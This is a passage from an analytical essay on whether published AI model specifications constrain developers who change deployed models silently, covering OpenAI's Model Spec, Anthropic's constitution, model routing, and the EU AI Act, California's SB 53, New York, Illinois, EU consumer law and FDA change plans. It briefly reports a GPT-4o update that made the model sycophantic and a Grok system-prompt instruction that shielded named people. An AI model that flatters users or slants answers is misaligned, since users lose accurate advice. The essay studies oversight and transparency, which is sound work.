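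Anthropic similarly warns in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the document. It promises to be open, for example in system cards, about how Claude's behaviour "comes apart from our intentions". That promise applies more clearly to training failures than to deliberate limits. Anthropic intended the hidden limits on Fable 5, although it did disclose them in the system card.

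In the January 2026 edition of its constitution, Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. It is unclear how this applies to steering vectors, one of the methods Anthropic named for limiting Fable 5, because a steering vector is arguably neither guidance nor training.

### Hidden instructions and honest models

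OpenAI reserves the right to give its models instructions that nobody else sees. In the October 2025 edition of its model specification, the company notes that developers may not know its system messages exist, and that users may not know when ChatGPT has dropped part of a long conversation.

It balances this with two promises about ChatGPT and the other products it offers directly to consumers. The first is never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. An instruction like the one that shielded Musk and Trump in Grok's February 2025 prompt would presumably break this promise. The second is to provide further transparency when OpenAI adapts the model's behaviour "in significant ways", for instance through system messages or because of local laws.

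Both promises are among what OpenAI calls its red-line principles. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the October 2026 edition with the previous one and found these principles unchanged, so the promises very probably still apply.

The promise of further transparency comes closest to a duty to announce changes, but OpenAI decides what is significant, and the clause sets no deadline. It is also unclear whether answering with a different model counts as adapting a model's behaviour. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its API to follow the same principles but doesn't require it, and says users can always get "a transparent experience" in its own products. In October 2025 that description overstated ChatGPT's transparency, since users had found a month earlier that it was answering with models they hadn't selected.

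OpenAI also commits in the Spec to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This doesn't clearly rule out a router that favours cheap models, since such a router can save money without changing how any model writes.

The Spec is more demanding about the model's honesty. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The October edition prohibits the model from slanting its answers, without the user's knowledge, based on what it knows about them. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* quotes OpenAI as writing that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. Users have often had to wonder whether an earlier version would have answered better. No rule about the model's conduct can settle that, and an honesty rule doesn't ensure that a model will give its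 own name correctly.

### Changes to the rules and changes to the behaviour

OpenAI dates each edition of the Spec and gives it a separate web address, so people can compare the current text with older ones. One surviving edition, dated 11 April 2025, came out 13 days before OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update that broke the Spec's rule against sycophancy. OpenAI also has a public change log on GitHub and lists some Spec revisions in the same notes as its model launches.

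Critics can use this record to dispute changes without testing a model. According to the October 2026 change log, controlling side effects is now a user-level principle. It had been a root-level rule, which neither users nor developers can override. thezvi objected to the demotion, although he relays a view that it makes little practical difference.

OpenAI says that published rules constrain change "by requiring any change to be explicit", but this applies only to changes in the rules themselves. OpenAI can change how ChatGPT behaves without editing its Model Spec, and then there is no explicit record of the change unless the company creates one.

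### Whether silent change weakens a specification

The worry can be put as a short argument:

1. A specification limits a developer's discretion only if outsiders can compare the models' behaviour with it.
2. Each comparison holds only for the configuration that someone tested.
3. The developer can change that configuration without outsiders noticing.
4. So good results in the past don't show that the model follows the specification now.

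A specification can limit a developer even without outsiders. OpenAI's researchers, lawyers and product staff use the Spec to review one another's proposals, and an employee who objects to a change can point to the text. But this didn't prevent the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Without an outside comparison, users have little besides the developer's word to show that the limit is working.

Comparison became easier in one respect in March 2026, when OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios designed to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. Outsiders can use it to repeat the same test after an update. But the October 2026 edition of the Spec gives them less to test against in places. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise good judgement where their instructions don't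 address the situation. The company also removed most of its detailed rules on style, so users who notice that ChatGPT has become curt have fewer rules to cite. OpenAI had a sensible reason for the removal, which according to Infobae was that the right style depends on each user's language, culture and preferences.

A test of one configuration can also be useful evidence about others. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that its later GPT-5 models all scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance with the Spec, so one model's result is a fair guide to the next model's overall score.

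An overall score can hide a serious failure. If 2% of the scenarios test for sycophancy and an update cuts compliance on those from 90% to 50%, the overall score would fall by only 0.8 points. Detecting even a drop in the overall score from 87% to 84% with 80% power would take about 2,200 scenarios before the update and another 2,200 after it. Scores for each section of the Spec are therefore much more useful, and OpenAI publishes a chart of them.

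As for changes that outsiders don't notice, OpenAI has announced many of its updates on the day. The argument needs only the possibility, and the late disclosures about o4-mini and thinking time are enough to establish that. How quickly an old result loses its value depends on how often things change. If changes arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance that nothing has changed after $t$ years is

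$$P(\text{no change}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues estimated 0.8 to 2.2 likely changes a year. The chance that an endpoint is unchanged six months after an audit is 67% at the lower rate and 33% at the higher. Many such changes are harmless, and the rates may differ for ChatGPT or Claude. But the conclusion seems right in a slightly weaker form, which is that past conformity is evidence of present conformity, though weaker evidence each month until someone repeats the test.

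#### The reply that every model is bound

A developer can argue that its specification applies to every model behind the product name, so moving a message between them breaks no promise. Nick Turley appealed to OpenAI's Model Spec in this way when he defended ChatGPT's safety routing in a post that Willison (2025) quotes.

Routing may have brought some replies closer to OpenAI's Model Spec. In OpenAI's tests, the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking were "distinctly more compliant" than GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant. If those scores carry over to sensitive conversations, users whose messages were routed from GPT-4o to a reasoning model probably got replies that followed the Spec more closely.

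But the same scores are the reason a user or auditor needs to know which model answered. Suppose a reasoning model follows the Spec in 90% of cases and a fast model in 75%. If the router sends one message in five to the reasoning model, compliance across the product is

$$0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 75\% = 78\%$$

An auditor who tested only the reasoning model would report 90%. If OpenAI then changed the router to send that model one message in 20, overall compliance would fall to about 76%, even though neither model had changed and the same text still applied to both. The reply establishes what the developer owes its users, but it doesn't help them find out whether they are getting it.

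The reply is also weaker for Anthropic, because some specialised Claude models don't fully fit the constitution. If Anthropic routed messages to one of those, users could be talking to a model the constitution doesn't fully cover without knowing it. The fallback models Anthropic lists for refused requests are all ordinary Opus and Sonnet models, so they don't raise this problem.

#### Quiet repairs

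Developers sometimes need to change a model quickly to follow their own specification. For example, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt overnight, and it would have been unreasonable to make users wait for a two-week notice period to expire.

This is a strong argument for making repairs quickly, but it gives developers little reason to leave them unannounced. A developer can deploy a repair at midnight and post one dated sentence about it in the morning. If the repair fixes a weakness in a safety filter, the developer may have good reason to withhold the details for a while, but rarely the date. Users also need to know about repairs because the fault may have affected advice they have already taken. Without announcements, outsiders could not distinguish a developer that quickly fixes every breach from one that has never had a breach.

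### System cards for small updates

System cards could fill part of the gap, but in May 2025 OpenAI tied them to major launches, which left out routine updates to GPT-4o. OpenAI published a release note for the sycophantic update of April 2025 and two explanatory posts after rolling it back. The faulty o4-mini version of June 2025 almost certainly had no system card while people were using it, because OpenAI hadn't announced it.

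By August 2026 OpenAI had published a card for at least one incremental update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna and came out on 6 August, the same day they reached ChatGPT. The card is much more informative than the ChatGPT release notes, which described Sol's improvements in one sentence.

The card also shows that "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two models at the same time, because people using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, or ChatGPT Work still had the July versions. OpenAI labels the two "July" and "August" in the card. A researcher who reports a score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" from that period should include that label, or readers won't know which model the score belongs to.

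When Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, it revised the existing card rather than issuing a new one. This keeps everything in one place, but a new card for each version preserves the old claims better.

Cards are poorly suited to the smallest changes. Nobody would write one for a single line in a system prompt, yet Anthropic's one-line limit on the length of Claude's answers lowered scores on one of its tests. Anthropic's two postmortems on Claude's quality documented such changes as a card would, but only after the changes had caused harm.

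### Adding a history of the models

Several people have proposed parts of a remedy, though not as amendments to a specification. Willison wanted prompts published automatically, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues wanted lasting access to exact versions, and the developer who complained about Gemini's redirect wanted dated names that never move. A specification could combine these ideas in a change history linked to its own rules. Each entry would give the date, the product names affected, the type of component changed, the edition of the specification that the company was training towards, and the compliance score for each section before and after. For a router, it would also give the share of messages that each model answers. OpenAI already has dated editions, release notes and a set of tests, so most of the extra work would be connecting them. A one-line change to a prompt might need only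 a date and a rerun of the tests.

The developer would also have to commit to keeping the history up to date. Otherwise the developer could stop publishing without breaking any promise, and readers might mistake the last entry for the current state of the model. Readers of xAI's prompt repository faced the same problem.

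## What the law requires when a deployed model changes

Developers must follow the law even if they rewrite their own specifications, but none of the main laws on deployed AI models in the European Union or the United States requires them to announce every change. AI safety laws deal mainly with models that might become more dangerous, while consumer law deals mainly with customers who don't get what they were promised. Most of the changes that annoyed users in 2025 and 2026 made a product worse without making it more dangerous, so consumer law fits them better.

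### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to keep each model's technical documentation up to date and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Developers must also keep information current for companies that build the model into their own products. The Act sets no minimum size for a change, so even a small one requires an update if it makes the documentation inaccurate.

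Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* links the documentation duty to the code's Measure 1.1. Signatories update the documentation for new versions of the same model and keep the old editions for ten years after the model's release. The documentation mostly describes how the developer built and trained the model, so new weights may well make it inaccurate, but a new line in a system prompt probably won't.

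The code's safety chapter covers only models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, and must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation. The code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power per answer. A developer making such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before release. For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose capabilities haven't changed.

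These triggers would have missed much of what users complained about. Raising a model's reasoning effort may require an update because it can make the model more dangerous. Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, and the change made the tool worse for many customers but hardly increased the risk of a catastrophe.

Users may not learn about an update even when the developer reports it. According to the safety chapter published by the European Commission (2025), the Act's confidentiality rules apply to what signatories send the AI Office. The code asks for public summaries only where they help to assess or reduce systemic risks.

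The Commission has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, seek access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it suspected that a developer had replaced a model under an old name, it could test the current version and, unlike a user, demand the documentation for both.

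### California's "substantially modified" models

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. National Law Review lists this reporting requirement among the duties already in effect.

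The report gives the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths in one incident. A system card can serve as the report. The required contents do not include a description of what changed, so a developer could publish a complete report and leave readers to find the differences by comparing two system cards.

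SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", so each large developer writes its own test for when a modification is substantial and must publish it as part of a safety framework. A developer could write a test that few modifications would meet, but outsiders can read it, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they don't need a framework, and the penalty clause covers only large developers.

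OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May. The document is both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU code. In it, OpenAI commits to recording why it accepts a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Such a record could help an auditor judge whether an update should have led to a new assessment.

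SB 53 also leaves open which earlier version a developer should compare a new one with. Suppose a model answers 10% of a set of dangerous chemistry questions, and the developer treats a rise of five percentage points as substantial. Ten updates that each add two points would take the model to 30% without any of them reaching the threshold. Comparing each update with the last version that had a report would close this gap.

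An earlier California law, AB 2013, uses similar wording more precisely. It requires developers to post documentation about their training data before releasing a generative AI system or a "substantial modification" of one, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. The law defines that phrase as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would very probably have met that definition. A court might not apply the definition to SB 53, though, because SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons, rather than flattery.

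An unannounced change can also make an old statement false. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. If a developer's system card says that a classifier blocks questions about nerve agents, and the developer later switches the classifier off, the card would mislead readers. It is unclear whether leaving the card online would break the law, because SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

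Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was confident it had complied. But the accusation concerned a new model, so it may do little to clarify when a modification is substantial.

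### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act requires the same kind of report for "substantially modified" models. It doesn't cover companies that only use, license or host other developers' models. A reseller that sold GPT-5 and delivered a cheap substitute might be committing fraud, but the act wouldn't require a report from it.

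The Assembly's version of New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* doesn't define the phrase either, but it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could use this power to specify which modifications count. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

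The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that this law, too, leaves "substantially" undefined. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The start date for the transparency reports is less clear, because the statute gives them no separate date and large developers' reports depend partly on the framework.

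The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is that a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the framework and reporting rules. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor could therefore ask for a list of the year's updates and check whether the developer applied its own test to each one. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

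Even an audit would not tell a user which model answered a question, because the auditor examines whether the developer followed its procedures and doesn't have to check that the documents match the software on the developer's servers.

Another Illinois bill, *SB3444*, takes a different approach to defining a substantial change. It would waive certain duties if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee a model differing materially, in capabilities or risks of critical harm, from one it has already evaluated. This is clearer about what to compare, but it depends on the developer's foresight, and OpenAI, for example, expected its April 2025 update to be subtle.

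### Consumer law in Europe

Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) wasn't written for AI, but it deals much more directly with users' complaints. It applies when a company supplies a digital service to a consumer over time and changes it by more than is needed to keep the service in line with the contract. The company may do this only if:

- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it;
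- the consumer pays nothing extra;
- the company informs the consumer clearly.

If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also describe it reasonably in advance on a *durable medium*, such as an email the consumer can keep. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the information or of the change, whichever is later. The consumer does not have this right if the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract.

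This exception would reward companies for keeping old models available. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, a European subscriber who relied on GPT-4o might have had a good argument for cancelling under Article 19. That argument became much weaker five days later, when OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

EU member states have had to apply the directive since January 2022. It can also cover free services if the company collects more personal data than it needs to provide them. A contract term doesn't bind consumers if it waives their rights under the directive before the company has told them about the change.

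*Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021) distinguishes discretionary changes from those that restore or maintain *conformity*, the standard a service has to meet under the contract and the directive. Repairing a fault in Claude would probably maintain conformity, so Anthropic wouldn't owe notice under Article 19. If the fault left the service below standard, customers could seek a remedy under other parts of the directive. If a defect appears during a contract for continuous supply, the company generally has to prove that the service conformed, which helps users who can't inspect its servers.

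Article 19 protects consumers, so a start-up that uses Gemini through the API normally has to rely on its contract with Google. Enforcement is also difficult. A consumer who doesn't know about a change won't know that a 30-day period might have begun, and few people would sue over a $20 subscription.

### Deceptive practices in the United States

The United States has no close federal equivalent of Article 19, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect their choices. The company doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone.

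Changing a model without notice isn't deceptive by itself. A company that advertises "our latest model" and replaces it with a better one has probably misled nobody. But if it sells access to a named model and sends some messages to a cheaper one under the same label, the label is false, and customers might have paid less had they known. A general notice deep in a help page might not be enough, because the FTC looks at the overall impression and fine print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading claim.

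Consumers can't sue under section 5, but many states have similar laws that let them. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can order the company to stop, and violating that order can lead to penalties.

It is unclear whether any court or regulator has yet applied these rules to an unannounced change in an AI model, though the pending suit by Claude subscribers may test them. Apple's iPhone updates are a useful precedent. In 2017 Apple acknowledged that software updates had slowed some older iPhones. Although it said this prevented sudden shutdowns caused by worn batteries, in 2020 it agreed to pay a €25 million fine in France, where the consumer protection authority objected that it hadn't told customers about the effect. It also paid $113 million to settle with more than 30 US states, without admitting wrongdoing.

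### Medical software with changes planned in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some AI software as medical devices, such as programs that look for signs of a stroke in brain scans. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a significant change to a device. That would be a heavy burden for software that improves with new data, so since 2022 the law has let manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan*.

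The FDA's guidance on AI software describes a plan for future changes that has three parts. The manufacturer first lists the changes it intends to make, such as retraining a stroke detector on images from a new type of scanner. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review, provided it follows the plan.

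If the plan requires the stroke detector to find at least 95% of strokes and a retrained version finds 93%, the manufacturer can't release that version under the plan. The manufacturer also can't use the plan to add tumour detection. The labelling should state that the device has such a plan, and the manufacturer should update the labelling when a change affects how people should use the device.

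Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer decides after a change whether it was large enough to report. An FDA plan leaves less room for self-serving judgements because the limits are written in advance and the agency has approved them. But a stroke detector has one task and a fairly clear measure of success, whereas nobody could list every way in which new training might change a chatbot that writes poems and gives tax advice. A chatbot developer could still commit to limits on a few measurable properties, such as sycophancy, refusals and accuracy on medical questions, and promise not to release an update that exceeds them without announcing it.

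### Three hypothetical changes

The table shows the likely result, for a large developer in December 2026, of making each of three changes to a popular chatbot without telling anyone. The developer could replace the model's weights but keep the name, add one line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, or send 1% of messages to an older, cheaper model that it has already documented.

| Rule | New weights, same name | One new line in the prompt | 1% of messages rerouted |
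|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Update documentation that is no longer accurate; update the safety report if its reasoning no longer holds | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a report if the developer's own test classes the change as substantial | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Article 19 of the EU directive | Inform consumers; they may leave if the harm is more than minor | Inform consumers, if a court takes the text literally | Inform consumers; some may be able to leave |
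| US law on deception | Depends on what the developer claimed | Depends on what the developer claimed | Likely a problem if the label names the wrong model |

New York and Illinois will largely follow the California row once their reporting duties begin.

#### New weights

The new weights are the clearest case for an AI safety report, but light retraining may not count as a substantial change. If the new version is friendlier but no more capable of anything dangerous, a developer could reasonably decide that SB 53 doesn't require a report. Article 19 of the directive would still require clear information about the change if it went beyond what was needed to maintain conformity. A user whose work depended on the old style might consider the harm serious, but the directive applies an objective standard, and a preference for the old model's tone probably wouldn't meet it.

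#### One line in the prompt

Whether SB 53 covers the prompt edit depends largely on what "model" means. The law defines a frontier model partly by the computing power used to train it, and a system prompt takes no training. But it also defines an AI model as a "machine-based system" that works out how to generate outputs from its input, and that system could arguably include the prompt. The narrower reading, which excludes the prompt, seems more likely for an edit that asks for shorter answers. If the edit told the model to ignore its rules on biological weapons, the developer would find it much harder to argue that nothing substantial had changed, and the EU code could also require a new risk assessment.

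Read literally, Article 19 requires companies to inform consumers of any discretionary modification, because the exception for minor harm affects only the advance notice and the right to leave. A company that edits its prompt every week would have to send a notice every week. A court might avoid this result by deciding that the customer bought a continually updated service, which includes ordinary edits. It is unclear how much a company could justify with that argument.

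#### Rerouting

The effect of rerouting depends on who gets the cheaper model. If the router picks 1% of messages at random, someone who sends 20 a day will get about six weaker answers a month, and the harm might well be minor. If the routing is sticky, as it was during Anthropic's faults in 2025, one user in 100 could get the cheaper model every time and have a strong claim to leave. The average is 1% in both cases, so a regulator would also need to know how the rerouted messages are spread across users.

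SB 53 probably doesn't apply because the developer hasn't deployed a new or modified model. Under US deception law, how the app labels its answers matters more than what percentage of them are affected. The developer has a much better defence if the app correctly names the older model beside each affected answer than if it displays the expensive model's name.

### Arguments against a wider duty to give notice

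A general duty to announce changes would close many of these gaps, but it would have drawbacks, the most serious being delay to urgent repairs such as the withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o. This is a strong objection to making developers wait for a regulator's approval, but not to requiring them to give notice. SB 53 already allows a developer to publish its report when it deploys a model, and a wider duty could allow developers to give notice within a day or two after an urgent repair.

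A public log of changes would be useful even if only programmers, researchers and journalists read it. A programmer who learns of a change can retest an app that thousands of people use, and if the log were machine-readable, her software could alert her automatically. Illinois will already require large developers to publish their risk summaries in such a format. Most people probably wouldn't read change notices, and if a chatbot interrupted them over every prompt edit, they would soon dismiss the important warnings too. Companies could save emails and in-app messages for changes likely to affect many users.

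Notices could also help attackers. Announcing that a filter has become weaker on one topic would be reckless, and even a dated entry might show attackers when to start probing. SB 53 addresses a similar problem by letting developers redact details from the reports it requires for reasons such as public safety, provided they describe and justify the redaction as far as those reasons allow. A log could follow the same rule, with a short delay for entries whose date alone would be dangerous.

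Developers also worry about the cost. A full risk assessment for every small update would be expensive and mostly pointless, and would encourage companies to save up improvements for a few large releases. Recording the date and type of each change costs much less, because a competent developer already needs those records to undo mistakes. SB 53 requires the report and, for large developers, the risk summaries when a model is "substantially modified", but doesn't define that phrase, so developers have a reason to interpret it narrowly. A separate duty to log smaller changes would weaken that incentive.

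Some developers accept part of this case. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require companies to update their system cards when they substantially modify a model. This requirement would still leave out most prompt edits, changed defaults and routing rules. The law would also need to define "substantially", preferably without leaving the definition to the developer.
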